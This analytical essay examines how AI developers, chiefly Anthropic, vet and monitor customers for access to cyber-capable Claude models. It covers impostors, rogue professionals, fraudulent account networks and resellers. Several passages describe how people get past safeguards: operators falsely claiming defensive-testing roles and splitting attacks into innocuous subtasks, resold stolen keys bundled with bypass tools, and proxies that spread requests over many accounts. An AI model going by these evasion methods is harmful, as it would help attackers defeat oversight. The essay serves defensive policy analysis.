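Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires stored data. It adds that some attempted misuse has involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which are hard to detect without looking for abnormal behavior over time. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It revised the policy in September after customers objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer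 Pushback*.

The planned compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will analyze a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings straight to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. The customer does have to provide the staff to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

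This could work well against a thief. If somebody steals Joanna's login, her firm wants to know and can quickly tell whether she was working at three in the morning. It could also help a bank catch a rogue employee. But if the company itself is misusing Claude, the warnings go to the people responsible. If the system flagged eight out of ten cases of misuse, a dishonest firm would stop none of them, where an honest firm might stop all eight. Anthropic can limit this risk by offering the arrangement only to well-established companies, and the program's terms restrict it to "eligible" organizations.

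Storing data separately may also make it harder to connect accounts at different companies. Anthropic says in its announcement that the system can detect patterns across accounts, but not whether it can compare different customers' data.

By early December, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available. In the meantime, organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the verification program for internal work with zero data retention. Retention is otherwise a condition of access, so Anthropic has to rely more on its other checks for exempt customers.

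Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support the human review of automated warnings that the program normally requires, so Anthropic currently accepts only exempt organizations there. This oddly limits the program on Bedrock to customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep.

### How much the safety argument depends on the program

One of Anthropic's two arguments about the cyber risk from Mythos is an "inability" argument, based on the limits of the model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic claims in the system card for those models that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached the company's second tier of cyber capability. A model in that tier could conduct complete operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a target. This argument would hold even if Anthropic approved the wrong customers.

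The other argument concerns serious harm below that tier, such as helping a skilled person break into a company. This argument relies much more on the program, because Anthropic blocks such work for the public and unlocks it for approved customers. Anthropic's earlier update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, said that preventing misuse of these capabilities would require highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

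Anthropic may have to rely more on the program as its models improve. In September, it called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the strongest cyber models it had released. Two months later, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Thezvi asks what test result would have convinced Anthropic that a model had reached the second tier. If a later model does reach it, Anthropic will no longer be able to argue that the model lacks the more dangerous capability, and customer checks will have to help contain it.

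Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that it found another 5,500 itself by scanning open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of these were critical or high in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. But these partners were a selected group that included some of the world's largest technology companies, so their results are a poor guide to what a typical Defense customer will achieve.

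Anthropic does not appear to have published how many applicants it approves, how many customers it has removed, or how often approved accounts have been misused. Removals would be the easiest of these to count, but a low number could mean either that customers behave well or that Anthropic misses most of the misuse. To tell which, an outsider would also need to know how often Anthropic's monitoring catches test accounts that deliberately misuse the model.

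## Impostors, rogue professionals and the signals used to vet customers

If a small testing firm has no well-known credential, Anthropic wants to see, among other things, a business registration at least a year old. A fraudster can register a company too, so the registration helps only if honest applicants are more likely than malicious ones to have it. The same goes for other signals a developer might consider, such as the age of an account, a record of paid bills or a job at a security company.

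### What a signal is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change the developer's mind. It is the share of malicious applicants who have the signal, divided by the share of legitimate applicants who have it. The developer multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × *P*(signal | malicious) / *P*(signal | legitimate)

A ratio below one is reassuring, a ratio above one is a reason for suspicion, and a ratio of one means the signal makes no difference.

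Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and that 90% of legitimate applicants and 30% of malicious ones have a year-old business registration. Malicious applicants are then a third as likely as legitimate ones to have a registration, so the odds that an applicant with one is malicious fall to about one in 30,000.

Malicious applicants can learn what the developer checks for. If 80% of them get a year-old registration, the ratio rises to 0.89 and the odds are about one in 11,000, which is hardly better than before the check. Honest firms still have to produce the document, and new ones still have to wait a year. An attacker has to wait too, but can register several companies on the same day.

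A signal stays useful for longer if it is much harder for an attacker to provide than for an honest applicant. The main difference between telling a model where you work and proving it to the developer is that proof is harder to fake.

### A claim made in a chat

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second.

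Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by telling the model they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

A user can claim to be a tester at a security firm in one sentence, and the model can't phone the firm to check. An impostor is therefore about as likely to make the claim as a real tester. The impostor may even be more likely to make it, because an honest tester may not bother to explain herself, while someone who expects a refusal has a reason to.

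A developer can instead look for evidence outside the chat, as Wybitul proposes. It can email an address on the firm's own domain, or call the number listed for the firm in a public register. An attacker would then have to get into the firm's email, recruit an employee or set up their own firm. A state-backed group could do any of these, but they take more effort than typing a sentence and leave more for investigators to find. Anthropic describes the operators lying to the model, but doesn't describe them showing anyone proof of employment, so the case is evidence against trusting unchecked claims, not evidence that a proper check of affiliation would have failed.

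Some attackers would pass such a check without lying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another spying group, GTG-10007, which targeted about fifty organizations. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another security company, QiAnXin. If he had mentioned the internship on an application for access, a call to Sangfor would have confirmed it.

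Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the attack went on for so long, and banned the group's accounts over the next ten days as it found them. By then, the group had broken into several targets.

### Impostors with genuine paperwork

North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their government takes most of their wages. An employer can spend weeks vetting an applicant and interview him face to face, so these cases give some idea of how well a false identity holds up under close examination.

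*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) gives KnowBe4's account of hiring a fake IT worker from North Korea in 2024. The company, which trains other companies' staff to recognize phishing, hired him as a software engineer for its AI team. It interviewed him by video four times and confirmed that he looked like the photograph on his application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. His background check came back clear because he was using the valid identity of a real American.

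At 9:55 p.m. on July 15, 2024, security software detected suspicious activity on the man's new company computer. He told the security team that he was fixing a problem with his router, then stopped answering. The team cut off the computer at about 10:20. According to Sjouwerman, KnowBe4 lost no data, partly because new employees start without access to its production systems.

Monitoring took 25 minutes to catch a man whom the whole hiring process had missed, but he made himself easy to catch by loading malware as soon as the computer arrived. Sjouwerman explains that these workers normally do the job they are paid for, which leaves monitoring much less to detect.

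Other impostors lasted far longer. One scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The workers used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies and earned more than $5 million for the North Korean government. One worker gained access to export-controlled data at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

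Two Americans who helped run the scheme, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months. They had set up companies with bank accounts to make the workers seem to belong to legitimate American businesses. The companies had no employees and did no business, but because the scheme lasted more than three years, any of them could have had a registration that was at least a year old.

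The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two further cases. In one, Erick Prince used his company to supply "certified" IT workers, knowing they were using false or stolen identities. A developer that asks an employer to vouch for an applicant has to consider that the employer may be part of the fraud.

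In the other case, Matthew Knoot kept company laptops at his home in Nashville for a worker in China who posed as "Andrew M.", a real American. The employers paid more than $250,000, and most or all of it was recorded in US tax and social security records under the real man's name. The fraud therefore created new official evidence that Andrew M. worked in IT. Anyone who later checked that employment history might have counted these jobs in the impostor's favor.

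Requiring a live photograph makes it harder to use a stolen document, but it doesn't stop a paid accomplice. In October 2026 the FBI warned that North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews and verify fake identities, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). The workers, who look for people short of money, paid Knoot $15,100 for about a year of help, roughly half the budget of the novice in the Clymer safety case. A single appearance on camera would presumably cost much less.

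None of these workers is known to have got into a trusted-access program, though Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a North Korean employment scheme among its cases of Claude misuse. The court cases also leave out employers who turned an impostor away, so a developer can't use them to estimate what share of impostors would pass its checks, which it needs for a likelihood ratio.

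### Signals that come from the same source

KnowBe4 based its hiring decision on a clean background check, references and four interviews, but together these were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The background check examined a stolen identity. The interviewers compared the man's face with a photograph he had supplied, so they could confirm only that the same man attended all four interviews. Sjouwerman also suspects that the company hadn't vetted the references properly, and he advises against relying on email references alone.

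For two signals *A* and *B*, the correct likelihood ratio is

*P*(*A* | malicious) / *P*(*A* | legitimate) × *P*(*B* | *A*, malicious) / *P*(*B* | *A*, legitimate)

The second fraction covers only applicants who already have signal *A*. A developer can replace it with the ordinary ratio for *B* only if the two signals are independent within each group. Signals from stolen identities usually aren't independent, because a thief who has one of a person's documents often has the others.

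Suppose that one in 10,000 applicants is malicious, and that a developer looks for a year-old registration, a payment card in the owner's name and a clean background check. Each signal appears in 90% of legitimate applications and 30% of malicious ones. If the developer treats the signals as independent, each one cuts the odds that an applicant is malicious to a third, and the developer concludes that only about one in 270,000 applicants with all three is malicious.

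But suppose that 90% of malicious applicants with the registration also have the card, that 90% of those with both also have the clean background check, and that the rates are the same for legitimate applicants. The second and third fractions are then 0.9/0.9, or one, so the card and the background check don't further help the developer distinguish malicious applicants from legitimate ones.

| What the applicant has | Odds if the developer assumes independence | Actual odds |
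|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Registration and card | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Registration, card and background check | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

Out of 100,000 applicants, ten would be malicious. The developer would expect an average of 0.27 of them to have all three signals, and so would probably expect to approve none of the ten, but the true average is 2.4. Requiring all three would also exclude 27% of legitimate applicants, compared with 10% if the developer required only the registration.

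A developer learns more from evidence that the same theft wouldn't provide. A thief who has Joanna's passport and bank details would still struggle if the developer found one of her former clients and asked them to join a video call with the thief. The developer can also compare the signals with each other. KnowBe4 later found that its applicant's names were inconsistent, and Sjouwerman lists conflicting addresses and birth dates as warning signs. A mismatch can be strong evidence even if each document looks fine on its own, though honest people also change their names and move house.

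### Professionals who turn to crime

Better proof of identity would not have exposed Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin. Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which helps victims of cyberattacks, according to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*. Martin worked for DigitalMint, where he negotiated for victims of ransomware attacks, in which attackers typically lock files and demand money to release them. Police arrested both men in the autumn of 2025 for carrying out ransomware attacks themselves.

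Goldberg and Martin had worked with Angelo Martino, another ransomware negotiator. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three men attacked several American organizations in 2023 with BlackCat ransomware and gave its makers 20% of the proceeds. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left roughly $320,000 for each man. The attacks also led to a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison.

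Martino also betrayed five victims he was negotiating for. He told the attackers how much the victims' insurance would cover and how much the victims were prepared to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. The attackers paid him for this information. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* adds that Martin became his coworker at the company only after the conspiracy had begun.

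While they were working in the industry, any of these men would probably have looked like an excellent applicant to a cyber access program. They had real names, relevant skills and employers who would have confirmed their jobs. Checking affiliation helps to screen out impostors, but it does very little to identify dishonest professionals.

An affiliation check can look better than it is. Suppose that 80 of every 100 malicious applicants are impostors and 20 are rogue professionals. Suppose also that a check of employers passes 90% of both legitimate applicants and rogue professionals, but only 5% of impostors.

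| Malicious applicants | Number applying | Number who pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Rogue professionals | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Both together | 100 | 22 | 0.24 |

The check stops 78 of the 100 malicious people, but 18 of the 22 who pass are professionals. Even if the developer improved the check until it stopped every impostor, those 18 would still pass. The developer would have to find them in some other way, probably by watching what they do with the model.

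Three criminal cases don't show how many security professionals would misuse an unlocked model. The share may be well below one in 10,000, and most of the industry has good reason to resent people like Martino. A developer could also argue that skilled attackers gain less from a model because they can already do the work. The three men carried out their attacks in 2023, long before any of the current access programs existed. But a model that works quickly and around the clock could help the same three people attack many more victims.

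Knowing a customer's real identity and employer also makes it easier to find that person after a crime. When Goldberg tried to flee, the FBI tracked him through ten countries. The prospect of being found may deter others, although it didn't deter him. The arrests came about two years after the attacks.

A record of useful security research has the same weakness. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. If the claim was true, a reviewer who checked his record would have found genuine payments for helpful reports.

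### Account age and payment history

Account age and payment history are sensible signals of payment fraud. A stolen card is often discovered when its owner disputes a charge, so a customer with a year of undisputed payments probably isn't using one. But someone who misuses a model may pay every bill on time. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well-resourced, and such a group has no need to risk detection to avoid a subscription fee.

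An attacker can get an established account by opening it well before using it. A criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used automated tools to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, get them through identity checks and save them for later operations. A year without incident on such an account would not show that its owner was legitimate. Creating accounts in bulk makes old accounts even easier to get, because they all age at the same time.

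Checking that the name and address on a payment card match those on an application is weak protection against a fraudster who can get stolen card records or a synthetic identity. One of the criminals in the same report ran a store that sold stolen card records along with the cardholders' full personal details. An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, describes another such store, as well as services that used AI to create synthetic identities, which typically combine real and invented details.

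Stolen accounts pose a different problem, because their age and payment history are genuine but belong to somebody else. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. In another case, attackers stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks against other targets.

If thieves prefer established businesses, an old account could even be more likely to be stolen than a new one. Suppose 90% of stolen accounts are more than a year old, compared with 60% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio for an old account would be 1.5, so a developer that relaxed its monitoring for loyal customers would make the thieves' work easier.

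### Who lacks the signals

A requirement also excludes legitimate applicants who can't meet it. In the first example, 10% of legitimate applicants and 70% of malicious ones have no year-old registration. Lacking one multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by seven, but only to about one in 1,400. Among 10,000 applicants, the developer would reject about 1,000 legitimate ones and an average of 0.7 malicious ones.

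The honest applicants whom vetting rejects will tend to lack the records or means of payment it relies on. New firms won't have a year-old registration, and students often don't have a firm to register. Someone who has recently moved to a country may have little financial history there. People without a bank card may have trouble paying for an account, and OpenAI's individual tier requires a paid plan.

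A ratio calculated for all applicants can be badly wrong for one of these groups. For example, a developer might ask for a year of card payments, which 90% of legitimate applicants and 30% of malicious ones can show. Among students, only 20% of honest applicants can show this, while 30% of malicious ones still can. A student's lack of payment history therefore gives a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.88, which is slightly reassuring. A developer using the ratio for all applicants, 0.7/0.1, would instead treat the student as seven times as suspicious as before.

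The developer could let students provide other evidence in place of a year of payments, such as confirmation from a university. This would be fairer, but malicious applicants could then choose whichever route was easiest for them. The confirmation would have to be about as hard to fake as the payments, and the university would have to answer the developer's questions.

### Whether the signals predict AI misuse

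To calculate a likelihood ratio for AI misuse, a developer has to compare malicious accounts with legitimate ones. No published comparison appears to cover account age, payment history or affiliation. Evidence that a signal predicts unpaid bills or disputed charges can't replace such a comparison, because a spy, a dishonest penetration tester and a card thief have different reasons to look respectable.

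The closest evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

Some features that investigators often use were not very informative. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. Whether people used the chat website, the API or a programming tool made no measurable difference.

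The kind of help people wanted was more informative. The 54 users who asked for help moving through a network they had already entered had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives such activities more weight. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude to other tools so that the model could carry out most of an attack by itself.

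These results support judging customers by what they do, but the study can't show how well that works. Guru and colleagues compared banned accounts only with each other, so they don't report how many honest penetration testers make the same requests. They also didn't test account age, payment history or affiliation.

Behavior could be a much stronger signal than any document. Suppose that half of malicious customers and one in 1,000 honest ones do something that triggers an alert. Malicious customers would then be 500 times as likely to trigger one, so an alert would raise the odds that a customer is malicious from one in 30,000 to one in 60. The developer would still have to investigate about 60 honest customers for each malicious one, but that is far more manageable than 30,000.

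Developers could test the older signals with data they already have. They could record each customer's account age, payment history and affiliation at approval, then see which customers they later ban. The comparison would be misleading if they watched some customers more closely than others. A developer that monitors new accounts more strictly because it considers them risky will catch more misuse on those accounts, which will seem to confirm its view. To avoid this, it would have to monitor old and new accounts equally closely throughout the test.

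## Fraudulent account networks and the resale of access

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so using the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

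A company that copies a model needs accounts that the developer wouldn't knowingly give it, as a banned attacker does, even though the company isn't planning a cyberattack. These copying campaigns therefore give some idea of how easily people can get such accounts.

### The accusations and Anthropic's response

Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

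None of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusations. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with them and supports the export controls that it says these campaigns justify. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026, according to Anthropic. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes that in February Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies.

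Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical evidence with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it called the routes fraudsters exploited most often. In April, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie.

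In a letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Uren. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three companies were using the same suppliers.

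### The market behind the accounts

Commercial proxy services, known in China as transfer stations, hold accounts with a developer and sell the use of them. Customers send requests to the service, which passes them to the model and returns the answers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

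Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to describe this market mainly as a tool of Chinese AI labs. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists use it too. Different businesses supply accounts, phone numbers, payment services and the proxy itself, so a developer that shuts down one leaves the others in place. She draws on desk research and informal conversations, and marks several of her claims as unverified.

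Academic studies offer firmer evidence that unofficial access is common. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with papers from two major AI conferences and found 92 projects that called commercial language models. Of these, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. They then traced the resellers' web addresses through other public code and identified 17 services that 187 research papers had used. Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of these services. A developer that checked the researchers' universities would have learned nothing about the account holder.

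In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free use of 64 AI services so that other software can call them. Of these projects, 93% were new that year. The study counts projects, not users, so it can't show how much access is passed on. It does show that terms of service achieve little by themselves. Of the 62 services with available terms, 48 restrict account sharing and 50 restrict passing access on.

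Some resellers advertise openly to criminals. The security company Okta examined one called Poison Claude, which charged 5% to 15% of the official price and relied partly on promotional credits for new cloud accounts. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026).

### The customer's customer

The developer checks the account holder, but the person using the model may be an intermediary's customer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such an intermediary gives each client its own credential, then forwards each request under one of the accounts it manages with the developer. The developer sees only that account, although the intermediary knows which client sent the request. Many ordinary businesses use the same arrangement.

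In its September report, Anthropic describes an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had written the whole application in about an hour. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user would have attributed this customer's interest in poxviruses and the other customers' activity to the same person.

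Users sometimes don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. He had not evaded any checks, and Anthropic's checks on its customers would not have covered him because he was Moonshot's customer.

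People other than the account holder can reach a model in four main ways, and each affects a safety case differently.

Joanna, the hypothetical penetration tester, lets a friend use her account. This adds one user, whom she knows, and she risks losing her own access if he misuses it. A safety case could allow for voluntary sharing like this by assuming slightly more users than approved accounts.

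An approved customer who resells access may never learn who the buyers are, and has a reason to hide them from the developer. One mistaken approval can then give dozens of people access, so the number of misusers can exceed the number of malicious applicants the developer approves.

In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and had resold access along with tools for getting around the safeguards. Microsoft later named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities. As with other stolen accounts, stricter vetting would not have helped. But the account holder is a victim who wants the theft to stop, so the developer can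 ask about suspicious activity and expect an honest answer.

When a company builds a model into its own product with the developer's permission, the product's users can reach the model without an account with the developer. Hou and colleagues mention a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a free programming assistant, though Chipotle itself was a legitimate customer. For such products, the safety case has to cover the product's own limits and user checks, which is why Anthropic's cyber program requires separate approval for serving clients.

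| Arrangement | What may reveal it | Honest use that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Willing sharing | Activity from two places at once | One person working on a laptop and a remote server |
| Paid resale | Accounts with shared payment details, coordinated traffic, many unrelated subjects | A university department or a consultancy |
| Stolen keys | A sudden change in location, volume or purpose; an unexpected bill | A customer starting a new project |
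| Legitimate products | Requests unrelated to the product | A product that has added a feature |

### How reliable the signs are

High volume is the most obvious sign of resale, but a large network can keep the volume on each account low. Anthropic's figures for three of the campaigns give these averages, assuming that every account was active throughout:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Average per account per day |
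|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

An account that sends six messages could belong to somebody chatting with Claude over lunch, and even one that sends 860 might not stand out from a busy programming tool that makes requests automatically. The developer therefore has to compare accounts with each other, as Anthropic did when it noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.

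Comparing accounts also produces mistakes. Suppose one account in 200 belongs to a resale network, and 60% of network accounts share a payment card with another account, compared with 2% of honest accounts. Only about 13% of the accounts that share a card would then belong to a network. If the developer banned them all, it would remove nearly seven honest accounts for each network account.

A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose that, among accounts that share a card, half of the network accounts and 1% of the honest ones also have traffic coordinated with another account. About 88% of the accounts with both signs would belong to a network. But employees of a small company may share a card, work the same hours and run the same software. If 20% of the honest accounts that share a card also have coordinated traffic, the figure falls to 27%.

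Anthropic can ask for identification when it sees signs of resale, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. This is better than banning every suspected account immediately, since most honest customers can produce a passport, but some still lose access. Users in China often report sudden suspensions, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Some of them are ordinary users whom Anthropic meant to exclude because of where they live, so their suspensions can't be counted as errors in detecting resellers.

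By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting much better results, estimating in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. It focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, the text Claude writes while working out an answer, which is especially useful for training another model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricted moving this reasoning between accounts, used classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and penalized persistent abusers.

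The reported 90% to 99% reduction in attacks doesn't show that Anthropic became that much better at keeping out fraudulent customers, because much of the defense works by making an account less useful to a distiller, even if nobody knows who holds it. A reseller whose customers only want help with programming could operate much as before. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the results on its own platform, without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers.

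Anthropic says the safety system's false-positive rate is under 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If this rate applies to individual requests, the system would wrongly block fewer than 10,000 of every ten million honest requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers could be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

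### What a reseller does to a ban

The novice in the Clymer safety case loses time replacing each banned account. A reseller's customer avoids this work because the reseller sends the next request through another account, and the customer may not even notice the ban.

In the invented example in which 20 bans added either 400 hours or 10 hours to a project, buying access from a reseller would add almost no time. The project would take about 300 hours, including the time spent finding jailbreaks. A developer that asks its red team to obtain replacement accounts, but not to try buying access, could therefore overestimate the delay from bans by hundreds of hours.

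The reseller has to pay for new accounts, but it can spread the cost among its customers. If a service the size of Poison Claude lost 100 accounts a month and paid $30 to replace each one (both figures are invented), the bans would cost each of its 881 customers about $3.40 a month, which the novice could easily afford.

Resale also weakens the defense Brown and colleagues proposed against split-up questions, because a proxy service can spread one person's requests over many accounts and mix them with other people's.

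Buying from a reseller is also risky for an attacker, because the reseller can read every request, as Okta warns, and may sell the records. Someone planning a serious crime would have to trust a stranger with the plans, although a reseller running an illicit business has little reason to call the police.

The attacker may also get a different model from the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their patterns of answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when they used it directly and about 37% through the resellers. Such substitutions make resold access less useful for a difficult project, but a safety case can't rely on them because an attacker may still get the advertised model.

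### What prices could reveal about stricter checks

Most of these accounts probably had to pass only ordinary sign-up checks. Before April, registering for Claude required a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address, according to Qian. The 24,000 accounts in the February report therefore show that basic checks are weak against organized suppliers, but not that those suppliers could pass the vetting for a trusted-access program.

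Alibaba's campaign began after Anthropic introduced ID checks, but Anthropic applied them only to selected users. Without knowing how many of the 25,000 accounts were checked, nobody can calculate how often fraudsters passed. Anthropic's statement that fraudsters had exploited its security research programs is a little more worrying for trusted access, because people apply to those programs for a professional purpose. Anthropic doesn't say how strict the programs' checks were, and a program that gives out free credits may have required very little of applicants.

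Resale prices could help show whether the ID checks made a difference. In May, about a month after the checks began, Qian found that resellers were still charging as little as 10% of the official price. The checks could have had an effect despite these low prices, because a reseller's discount depends on many things besides the cost of an account. Resellers can use free credits, divide one subscription among several people, pay with stolen cards, substitute cheaper models or sell their customers' conversations. They may also have had a stock of older accounts that Anthropic hadn't asked to verify.

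A more useful figure would be the price difference between accounts that have passed an ID check and otherwise identical accounts that haven't. If an ordinary account cost $5 and a verified one $35 (invented prices), the check would add about $30 to the cost of replacing a banned account. To test a stricter tier, a developer would want to know the price of an account approved for that tier, how many are on sale, how long they last and whether they really unlock the model.

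No published source appears to report what an approved account in OpenAI's or Anthropic's cyber programs sells for. The closest precedent comes from Worldcoin, which issues digital identities to people who have their irises scanned. According to Qian, traders recruited people in Cambodia and Kenya to be scanned and sold the scans for under $30. She also reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete in-person checks for AI accounts.

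The price of a Worldcoin scan suggests that paying a real person to take part in an identity check can be cheap, though it can't be treated as the price of a verified Claude account. At $30 each, 20 identities would cost $600, or 2% of the novice's budget. This matters most for tiers that rely mainly on identity and the applicant's own description of their work. The person paid for the check couldn't easily also provide a testing firm that has published research, certified staff and recent clients.

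A supplier with more money could try to build such a firm. Anthropic says that MiniMax created a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to its parent. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Anthropic suspects that MiniMax built it to collect people's conversations with those models. A program that checks a company's registration but not who ultimately controls it could approve such a company, though this one isn't known to have applied to any program.

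As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Vetting may have discouraged them, but there are other possible reasons. Distillation takes a huge number of requests, which would be conspicuous among a small group of approved customers, and a public model may have been good enough. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from the public Fable model, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. This is evidence that safeguards applied to all users can deter extraction, and also that people readily switch to models that are easier to exploit.

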